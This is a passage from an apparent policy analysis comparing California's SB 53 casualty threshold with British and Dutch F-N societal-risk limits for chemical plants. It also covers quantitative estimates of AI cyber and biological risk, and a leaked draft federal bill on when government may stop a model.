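The single-incident rule is also simpler. The pension case went through three courts, and the judges disagreed about whether one sentence described one loss or thousands. For a product with a billion users, a raw total reflects how many people use it more than how dangerous it is. These are good reasons not to replace "a single incident" with "50 linked deaths a year" in the definition of catastrophic risk, but weaker reasons to ignore totals altogether, because the first argument fails if nobody tracks them.

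Adding up harm across incidents is most useful for reporting. Every six months, a large developer could send the state a count of suspected serious harms, grouped by apparent cause and compared with usage, while still reporting individual incidents promptly. A regulator could use the results to decide which products to investigate.

Adding up harm across incidents could help with assessment in a narrower way. If a legislature restored the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft, a developer would have to consider mass theft by a model but would not have to forecast every death linked to its product. Adding up harm could also help determine coverage. A poor record could move a developer into a stricter tier, much as an accident can disqualify a chemical process from the EPA's lightest tier.

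Totals are least useful for liability. In the drug example, the chatbot caused 200 of the 600 deaths, so without other evidence there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any particular death. A civil court normally requires proof that the product more likely than not caused the death, so all 600 families would lose if they relied on the statistics alone.

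## How do safety regulators combine the number of deaths with their probability?

Counting past deaths would not reveal the risk from System A, the hypothetical AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Chemical safety regulators try to control the risk of rare, large accidents before they happen. They estimate how often accidents of each size are likely to occur and compare each estimate with a frequency limit that gets stricter as the number of deaths rises.

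Britain and the Netherlands have both used limits of this kind, but the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter for accidents that kill 50 or more people. They also differ over whether one large accident is worse than many small ones that kill the same number in total. Depending on the answer, System A breaks the limit by either the smallest or the largest margin of the three invented systems.

### Drawing an F-N curve

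An F-N curve shows how often per year (F) an analyst expects accidents that kill at least N people. The analyst lists the possible accidents, then estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. The table gives these estimates for an invented chemical plant. Its frequencies are per million years, so 50 means a 1-in-20,000 chance each year.

| Accident | Deaths | Expected number per million years |
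|---|---|---|
| A hose leaks | 1 | 5,000 |
| A pipe breaks | 10 | 500 |
| A tank splits | 60 | 50 |
| A tank splits while the wind blows towards a town | 500 | 1 |

The analyst then picks a number of deaths and adds up the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least that many. For 10 deaths, the total is 500 + 50 + 1 = 551 per million years. Repeating this for every number of deaths gives the whole curve.

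A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph with a simple formula:

F(N) = C/N^a

C is the highest frequency the regulator allows for accidents with at least one death. The exponent, a, sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths increase. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if a is 1, and 100 times as rare if a is 2. Analysts usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, which makes the limit a straight line with a slope of −a.

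With an exponent of 1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on the line, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*. The regulator is then roughly neutral between one accident with 100 deaths and 100 accidents with one death each. A regulator that is averse to large accidents uses a higher exponent.

### Fifty deaths, once in 5,000 years

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

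HSE based the figure on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived near several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion therefore rests on a political decision about one community, but its origin is on record, whereas California's legislative committees left no explanation for the figure of 50 in SB 53.

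HSE and California's legislators seem to have chosen the same number, 50, by coincidence. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but more importantly, the British test also limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 50 people. If a developer estimated a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance that its model would cause a cyberattack that kills 60 people, the risk would be 2.5 times the British limit of 1 in 5,000. A 1-in-20,000 chance would be well within the limit. SB 53 requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", and a developer could plausibly argue that this covers both risks, one of them or neither.

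California could not replace those words with "1 in 5,000", because the British figure is the greatest risk that a plant may impose on its neighbours, while SB 53's definition determines which risks a developer must examine. A developer has to examine a risk to tell whether it exceeds such a limit, so a frequency cutoff for deciding which risks to examine would have to be much lower.

HSE tolerates risks in the range below the British limit only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, an operator had to adopt a sensible safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10. A measure expected to prevent 0.2 deaths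 over its lifetime would be worth £330,000, so an operator close to the limit might have to spend up to £3.3 million on it. SB 53 imposes no comparable duty below its threshold.

HSE described its figures, including the 50-death criterion, as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", and said in 2001 that some of its criteria for multiple deaths were under review. It has since withdrawn its guidance for chemical sites, in which it told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce risk reductions because of societal risk (the danger of many deaths at once) alone. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith nevertheless describe the 2001 document as widely used in industry to set the boundaries of tolerable risk.

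### The Dutch line

The Dutch line for industrial plants starts at 10 deaths and has an exponent of 2:

F(N) = 10^-3/N^2

*Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2023) is a policy on environmental permits that the province of South Holland has applied since January 2024. Its figures allow accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and those with 1,000 or more once in a billion years.

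HSE's 2001 document gives only a single point, which its later guidance for chemical sites extended into a line with an exponent of 1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the formula for this line is F(N) = 0.01/N. The next table compares the invented plant with both lines, again per million years.

| Accidents that kill at least | Expected at the plant | British limit | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 5,551 | 10,000 | None |
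| 10 people | 551 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 60 people | 51 | 167 | 0.28 |
| 500 people | 1 | 20 | 0.004 |

The plant is within the British limit at every point, yet it exceeds the Dutch limit by between 55 and 250 times.

Dutch officials have some discretion when a plant exceeds the line. The line has been a reference value since a minister defined it in 1993, and Provincie Zuid-Holland treats it as one. If a plant's risk is above the line, the province looks at a second calculation that leaves out workers at certain neighbouring hazardous sites, and then a third that includes extra safety measures. If the result is still above the line, the province decides whether the risk is acceptable. Leaving out the neighbouring workers can bring a plant under the line without making anyone safer, although the province requires the operator to keep those workplaces informed.

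Dutch national policy has moved away from the curve. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from a network of Dutch safety experts, an evaluation found that the concept and the graph did not match how officials and citizens think about danger. The government replaced the assessment with "attention areas", zones in which a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Local authorities must still take account of the chance that 10 or more people will die, but the zones depend almost entirely on severity. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note from the Dutch public health institute, explains that the software used to draw the zones includes scenarios with frequencies as low as 10^-20 a year.

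South Holland kept the calculation because it is densely populated and has a lot of heavy industry. According to its policy, the curve helps officials find the scenarios that contribute most to the risk and see how much a safety measure would achieve. A map cannot easily show either. The Dutch experience is still a warning for AI legislators, because officials had trouble with the graph even with familiar chemicals and a standard method.

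### Systems A, B and C against the limits

System B has a 50% yearly chance of one accident that kills 40 people, and System C kills 200 people a year, one at a time. The table shows how far each invented system exceeds the British criterion at its original point, the British line with an exponent of 1, and the Dutch line. It extends the Dutch line to 10,000 deaths to include System A.

| System | British criterion for 50 deaths | British line | Dutch line |
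|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 times | 1,000 times | 100 million times |
| B | Within the limit | 2,000 times | 800,000 times |
| C | Within the limit | 20,000 times | Not covered |

By itself, the British criterion picks out only System A, just as SB 53's casualty threshold does. It adds a probability to a cutoff of 50 deaths but still excludes smaller accidents. The line includes them because it sets a limit for every number of deaths.

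The British line ranks the systems by expected deaths. Systems A, B and C are expected to kill 10, 20 and 200 people a year, and dividing each figure by 0.01 gives the multiples in the table. On the Dutch line, System A moves from last place to first. System C comes last partly because the Dutch line starts at 10 deaths, but if the formula applied to single deaths, System C would exceed the limit by a factor of 200,000 and still rank below the other two.

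A much smaller change in the exponent would also change the ranking. If the lines start from the same value of C, System A overtakes System B at an exponent of about 1.13 and overtakes System C at about 1.33. A legislature that adopted an F-N limit would therefore have to decide how much worse a large accident is than several small ones, and a seemingly technical choice between exponents of 1 and 1.5 could determine which products it regarded as most dangerous.

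Some aversion to large accidents is justified. An accident that kills 1,000 people in one town can overwhelm hospitals and leave nobody to run local services, while 1,000 deaths spread across a country do neither. Provincie Zuid-Holland says the ultimate purpose of its line is to prevent social disruption. Companies may have their own reasons, since some never recover from a major accident, according to *Societal risk criteria*, a guide by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland.

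But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. The Dutch line allows 100 expected deaths per million years from accidents that kill 10 people, but only one from accidents that kill 1,000. A regulator that enforced this strictly could spend large sums preventing an unlikely disaster when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. HSE also became more cautious about explicit mathematical weighting for large accidents. Its withdrawn guidance noted that research had questioned such weighting, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths a year instead. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* tells assessors to consider the potential for many people "being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

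### Limits for one plant

The multiples in the table should not be taken literally, because both lines apply to a single plant or similar activity. HSE's examples are all of one company's chemical units on a site, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that a billion people use differs from a chemical plant at least as much as a dam or a stadium does.

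A limit for one plant also allows a great deal of harm across an industry. If all of the roughly 11,000 sites under the EU's chemical accident directive were at the British limit, the EU could expect about two accidents a year with 50 or more deaths. The actual death toll is much lower, so most sites must be far below the limit.

If lawmakers allowed one widely used AI model to create as much risk as 1,000 plants, System A would be exactly on the British line, System B would be at twice that level, and System C would be at 20 times that level. The ranking would be the same, but lawmakers would have to justify the figure of 1,000.

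Regulators can set the limit per unit of activity. The Dutch limit for transport allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 10,000 years for each kilometre of route, so a longer route is allowed a higher total risk. An AI limit might be set per million users, although this makes little sense for an attack whose victims have never used the model.

Companies can also exploit the choice of unit to make their risk look lower. Ministerie van VROM's *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a report on Dutch chemical plants, found that the risk of multiple deaths falls considerably "on paper" when a company splits and each part calculates its own risk. The split does not move the tanks or the people near them. An AI developer could similarly lower its calculated risk by assessing each version of a model separately.

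Regulators use a separate measure, individual risk, for deaths that happen one at a time. HSE's guideline for the public sets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on a person's yearly risk of death and treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If System C had a million users, each would face a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the upper limit. With a billion users, the risk would be 1 in 5 million, which HSE would normally regard as very low. However, HSE recognises that society may find the total risk unacceptable even when each person's risk is small.

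### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two invented plants show how the British line can lead to such a conclusion. Plant P has only one possible accident, which kills 100 people. Plant Q can have accidents of four sizes, and its curve stays at least 10% below the limit. The figures are per million years.

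| Accidents that kill at least | British limit | Plant P | Plant Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 10,000 | 110 | 9,000 |
| 10 people | 1,000 | 110 | 900 |
| 100 people | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| 1,000 people | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Plant P fails because its curve is slightly over the limit at 100 deaths, while Plant Q passes. Yet the expected number of deaths per million years is 33,300 at Plant Q and 11,000 at Plant P, and Plant Q could also have a far worse accident. The result depends only on the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by the most, regardless of how much risk there is elsewhere on the curve.

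The inconsistency appears when a regulator compares the same two options at different sites. Suppose an operator can expand a site with Process X, which adds 20 accidents per million years that each kill 100 people, or Process Y, which adds 300 that each kill 10. Process X adds fewer expected deaths. If the site already has an expected 90 accidents with 100 deaths, Process X raises the total to 110 and breaks the limit, while Process Y is allowed. If the site instead has an expected 800 accidents with 10 deaths, Process Y raises the total to 1,100 and breaks the limit, while Process X is allowed. Neither process affects the existing accidents, so it is hard to see why those accidents should reverse the choice.

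Evans and Verlander prefer a rule that minimises expected disutility. A regulator would score each possible accident by how bad it is, multiply the score by the accident's frequency, and add up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is the expected loss. A regulator averse to large accidents can give them higher scores. Squaring the number of deaths, for instance, produces totals of 100,000 for System A, 800 for System B and 200 for System C. The rule removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the exponent.

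Defenders of F-N limits can reply that the limits are not meant to be the only basis for a decision. HSE acknowledged that the method had drawbacks but considered it helpful "if used sensibly", given the lack of alternatives. In South Holland, exceeding the line leads to more calculations and then a political judgement. Officials who looked at both curves would presumably notice that Plant Q was worse.

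A different reply is that an average can hide an outcome society would never accept. HSE criticises pure cost-benefit tests for having no upper bound, and holds that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". A regulator could apply the same view within Evans and Verlander's rule by giving such outcomes a large enough penalty score, but would have to choose the number.

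HSE's practice moved some way towards the critics. Its guidance for chemical sites converted the British line into a limit of 75,000 expected deaths. This is apparently per million years, since the line adds up to that figure between 1 and 1,000 deaths. The limit equals one death every 13 years. Systems A, B and C would exceed it by about 130, 270 and 2,700 times, the same order as on the British line.

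Evans and Verlander's objection is convincing against a law that approves or bans a product solely by whether its risk crosses a line. It is weaker if crossing the line only triggers closer scrutiny, because regulators can then correct an unreasonable result.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

All of these tests depend on estimated frequencies. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) describes ASSURANCE, an EU project in which seven expert teams, including one from HSE, independently assessed the same plant. The plant stored ammonia in a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and had connections for ships, lorries and a pipeline. Every team received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff.

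Six teams estimated frequencies. The seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident. The results varied enormously.

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a lorry's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 |
| Distance at which ammonia from a ruptured ship's tank could kill 1% of people | 65 metres | 10 kilometres |
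| People affected by a single accident at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year | 20 | 2,000 |

Some differences had simple causes, such as one team analysing a 10-metre section of a pipeline while others analysed 966 metres or more of it. When the coordinators set the same lengths and hours of use for all teams, most of the frequency ranges narrowed, with the highest estimate between 10 and 100 times the lowest.

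The estimates for the lorry's unloading arm still differed by a factor of 14,000. One team had included accidental movement of the lorry and faulty connections. It had no data on these, and its guesses about them affected its estimate more than the evidence on mechanical failure did. Its estimate may have been too high, but the other teams' estimates could have been too low, since a lorry can drive off while still connected.

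The teams disagreed about what a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the entire contents escaped into the air at once, and others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid in. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the scenario's definition as a more important source of uncertainty than any of the frequency estimates. SB 53 does not define "incident", so two developers could produce very different estimates for what they both call the same risk.

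The teams agreed more on priorities, and nearly all of those that estimated frequencies chose the same accidents as the most and least likely. Every team that estimated frequencies also placed the plant above the Dutch line, but this is weak evidence that their estimates were reliable, because the coordinators had invented an unrealistically dense population next to the site. With fewer neighbours, the same spread of estimates could have led some teams to place the plant above the line and others below it.

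A regulator cannot solve this problem just by asking each team how confident it is. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' own margins of error were significantly narrower than the differences between their estimates. The gaps between Systems A, B and C on the British line are also small compared with the errors found in ASSURANCE. System B exceeds the limit by only twice as much as System A, so if experts had to estimate the frequencies, such an error could easily reverse the order.

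The Netherlands responded to such differences by standardising the calculation. According to RIVM, the law now prescribes the software and inputs such as the failure rates of tanks and pipes. This is meant to help different analysts get similar answers, and to have experts debate the method nationally instead of in every permit application. It also makes it harder for operators to shop around for a favourable estimate.

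Standardisation makes the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The Dutch method represents every possible failure of an ordinary storage tank with three scenarios and assumes that gas spreads over empty ground. The ministry sometimes delays adopting new scientific findings because they could disrupt existing planning decisions.

The method also counts only deaths within two to three weeks of exposure, so it excludes injuries and later cancers. It leaves out scenarios that take more than a few hours to develop, on the assumption that people will have time to escape. And it excludes terrorism and sabotage, because their probability is hard to estimate and can change from year to year. Leaving out deliberate attacks is manageable for a chemical plant, where many accidents start with a corroded pipe or a faulty valve. It would be much more serious for AI, since one of SB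 53's main concerns is a person who deliberately uses a model to build a weapon.

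## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough for law?

Seven expert teams gave very different estimates of how often an unloading arm would fail at one ammonia plant, although engineers have decades of experience with such equipment. An AI developer has a harder task in estimating the probability of a catastrophe because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, the models change every few months, and some of the worst scenarios depend on what terrorists or criminals decide to do.

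Researchers have started to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their estimates are too rough to show whether a model is safe, but some legal duties need only a rough estimate. Leaving probability out of the law doesn't remove the need to estimate it, because a developer applying SB 53's 50-casualty threshold still has to decide which disasters are unlikely enough to ignore.

### A limit with two numbers

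Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds, which limit how likely an outcome of a given severity is allowed to be. In one of their examples, an AI system must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They do not suggest values for X and Y.

They argue that such a limit deals directly with harm to society, whereas a test of a model's abilities may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, which helps it spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a worrying estimate, that the risk is acceptable. And since the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can switch to better ones as researchers develop them.

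Limits from other industries are little help in choosing the values for AI because they vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

The total risk a limit allows also depends on how the regulator groups risks. American space regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. SB 53 lists three pathways to catastrophe, so a limit applied to each pathway separately would allow three times as much risk as the same limit applied to all of them combined.

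Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the threshold. The company then uses that level of capability, the capability threshold, to make decisions such as whether to release a model. If the company also estimates the risk of a particular model and finds it too high, that finding should not settle the release decision by itself, but the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

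### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Developers rely on capability thresholds because a model's abilities are easier to test than its risk, which also depends on attackers and defences. Governments often know more about attackers and defences than AI companies do.

Under this approach, nobody knows how much risk a given capability threshold allows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes safeguards hard to justify, because the company has not connected them to a specific way people could get hurt. Companies also apply the thresholds differently. Meta treats some as grounds for stopping a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide which extra safeguards to add. Developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. This margin should allow for tests that understate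 a model's abilities and for users who get around its safeguards.

Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This is sensible, since a developer should not have to answer for cyberattacks that would have happened anyway. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, total risk can grow without any company noticing, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

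Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack starts at 1 in 10,000, and each new model raises it by 10% compared with the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after 20 releases the chance is about 1 in 1,500, nearly seven times the original level.

European transport regulators make a similar comparison, but they require a new system to add no risk compared with the existing state of the art, so the total cannot gradually rise in this way. Koessler and colleagues prefer to state the added risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn against counting the risk that competitors are expected to add, since each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

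### From a ransomware gang to a dollar figure

The most detailed attempt to quantify AI risk concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios. In one of them, gangs of about ten skilled criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the damage without AI.

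| Quantity | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that carry out this type of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of breaking in (first of nine uncertain steps) | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

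The low and high estimates are 5th and 95th percentiles, so the researchers thought there was about a 10% chance that the true value lay outside each range.

Every step of the estimate requires judgement. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with an assumed 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about a third were gangs of this type and that, of these, 40% attacked companies of this size, 40% both stole and encrypted data, and 29% broke in through a software flaw, which left about 10 gangs. Some of these percentages came from industry surveys and others were guesses.

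A gang has to succeed at all nine uncertain steps, so the researchers multiplied the nine probabilities and got 6.4%. The yearly damage without AI is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each quantity. They measured AI models' ability with two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how likely a gang would be to break in if it used a model that could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess and a range, discussed the answers with the others, and then gave a second set of estimates. This took so much time that the researchers used human experts for only this scenario. For all nine scenarios, they had a language model answer as five invented specialists.

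A computer then drew values at random from the experts' ranges 100,000 times and calculated the damage each time. Based on the simulated experts' answers, the estimated annual damage with the best AI of late 2025 ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion (again the 5th and 95th percentiles), a 200-fold difference. With AI that could solve every task in both sets, it ranged from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much.

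Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their calculation assumes that criminals have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders add no new defences. It also produced some odd results, such as AI apparently reducing the damage in two other scenarios. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those the researchers had used for the world without AI, which lowered the average.

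SB 53 also calls for the chance that one attack will be enormous, which the output does not give. The top of its $8.8 million to $1.75 billion range is above $1 billion, but that figure is the total for many attacks that cost less than $1 million each, so no single incident comes near the threshold. The output would suit an aggregate criterion better. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the ranges express the experts' uncertainty, so they do not show how losses vary between good and bad years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model extreme events separately.

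### Rare attacks

Insurers have a standard way to estimate the chance of one enormous loss. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies a simple form of it to AI, called a compound Poisson process, in which harmful events occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. As an invented example, if serious AI-enabled attacks happened once every five years on average, and 1 in 100 of them caused more than $1 billion in damage, the yearly chance of passing SB 53's damage threshold would be about 1 in 500. The 1-in-100 figure would be especially hard to estimate because nobody has yet seen such losses. The basic version also assumes that one attack does not make another more likely, which is doubtful if criminals copy each other.

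Biological attacks are harder to model than ransomware. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends multiplying the chance of success at each stage for both, but notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while biological estimates depend mainly on expert opinion. It suggests consulting weapons specialists as well as biosecurity researchers.

Errors grow quickly in such a chain. If an attacker must complete five stages and has a 50% chance of success at each, the overall chance is about 3%, but at 60% per stage it is nearly 8%. Experts whose estimates were ten percentage points too low at every stage would underestimate the overall chance by a factor of 2.5. They could also miss a route to disaster completely, and no calculation would correct that omission.

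### How far apart are the forecasters?

Forecasters disagree even more about AI catastrophe in general. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%. The participants had months to persuade each other but were mostly unable to do so.

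The institute later brought together a smaller group of people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI. After long discussions, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. These forecasts are several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

Neither superforecasters nor AI specialists have a proven record on this kind of question. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events within a year or two, and AI specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried about AI.

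After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report acknowledges that experts disagree about the probabilities, but does not treat this as a reason to wait. It recommends that California be able to revise its thresholds over time, and even replace what the thresholds measure.

A disagreement this large does not always affect the legal result. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' 12% would be about 1 in 600 a year and the superforecasters' 2% about 1 in 3,600. The British transport rules treat the risk of an accident with 1,000 deaths as unacceptable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 10,000. The AI industry as a whole would exceed that limit on either estimate, although the tournament asked about a far larger disaster. But the forecasts do not measure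 how much of the risk comes from any one company's model, and the legal duty falls on that model's developer.

### The probability hidden in a severity threshold

A plain severity threshold, based only on how many people could be hurt, would not avoid this uncertainty, because almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to 51 casualties. A developer cannot assess every imaginable disaster, so it must decide which ones are too unlikely to matter. Under SB 53, the test is whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

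If one developer ignores any disaster with a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, and another ignores only those below 1 in a million, both could report finding no material risk. Readers couldn't tell that the first had accepted up to a thousand times more danger. Capability thresholds have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues note that a company without a stated limit on risk still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. All 12 companies in their study scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A stated limit would also let outsiders see if the company later relaxed it.

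This argument shows that a developer has to judge probability, but not that putting a number on the judgement improves it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. An official might trust "1 in 40,000" more than "unlikely", even if both came from the same guess. The argument therefore supports making developers disclose their estimates more strongly than it supports using a number to decide what they may do.

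How accurate an estimate must be depends on what the law requires. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an attack with more than 50 casualties between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. If the law required developers to examine any such risk above 1 in a million, they would have to examine this one, because the whole range is above that threshold. If the law instead banned models with a risk above 1 in 5,000, the estimate would be too imprecise to apply the ban, because that threshold falls inside the range.

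### Can anyone trust the estimates?

There is no accident record, so the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated by counting past cases. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing from the record alone that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one. Studying the steps that lead to a disaster can produce better estimates. Near misses such as the Hugging Face breach provide evidence about those steps, and Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on them.

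Rapid change is a more manageable problem. Because Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to test results, they can update the calculation for a better model without starting again. This stops working once models can solve every task in the tests, since the results no longer distinguish between them. Criminals and defenders also change their methods, so the figures for a world without AI need regular updates too.

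Deliberate attackers make probability harder to define because they can respond to safeguards. If one company blocks requests for help with malware, criminals may switch to a competitor's model, which lowers the first company's risk but leaves the total unchanged. Ransomware gangs' behaviour can still be studied statistically, because they want money and attack thousands of times. A terrorist group that wants to release a pathogen may try only once, so estimates for that scenario deserve much less confidence, although it could kill far more people.

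The hardest objection to answer is that companies would estimate their own risks. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose low numbers, and Koessler and colleagues concede that a formal calculation could make those numbers look more credible than they are. In the gang calculation above, cutting each of the four percentages by a fifth, a change small enough to defend, would reduce the final damage estimate by 59%.

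### Ranges, outside estimators and published assumptions

Requiring a range instead of a single figure would at least show how unsure a developer is. The EU's Code of Practice already accepts ranges, such as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, according to Ziosi and colleagues. But it also accepts a word such as "moderate", which reveals much less.

A law that used probability ranges would have to say which end counts. If a developer had to act only when the low end passed a limit, it would benefit from giving a wide range. If the high end counted, it would have a reason to do more research, but also to claim more certainty than it had. Experts are not reliably cautious either. Murray and colleagues found that some experts consistently gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, while others hardly did so at all.

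Outside estimators would help with the conflict of interest if they were independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe "external" reviews in which the developer chose and paid the reviewer, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Possible safeguards include a list of reviewers kept by the regulator, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish critical findings. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the work between assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. Neither could easily adjust an estimate to produce a particular total.

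Publishing the assumptions is probably the most useful of these remedies, because it lets outsiders find mistakes. In the ransomware model, for example, Murray and colleagues calculated how often a gang attacks in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year, and settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate calculated later in the model is 6.4%. At that rate, the two calculations would give roughly 550 and 625 attempts, both above the researchers' high estimate of 500. Using 550 instead of 200 would raise the estimated damage without AI from $102 million to about $280 million a year.

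The researchers had reasons to give more weight to the lowest figure, which was based on how many attacks ten people could realistically carry out, so their choice of 200 may be right. But readers can question that choice only because the researchers published the whole calculation. Some details of a biological scenario might help an attacker, so a developer could not safely publish all of them. It could give those details only to the regulator and still publish the final range, the main sources of uncertainty and the level of risk it had decided to accept.

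## Should a casualty number decide when a government may stop an AI model?

A rough probability estimate may be enough to justify making a developer examine a risk, but an order to stop a model needs a stronger justification because a mistaken one could cause large losses for the developer and its customers. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill in which Anthropic proposed using SB 53's figures for such orders. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

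The figures that critics ridiculed would probably have less influence than other parts of the draft on whether the government could stop a model. Under EU chemical law, by contrast, authorities must close a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient, without anyone having to forecast how many people an accident would kill.

### How the draft would work

Anthropic was circulating the draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded one of the two figures, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

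Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model.

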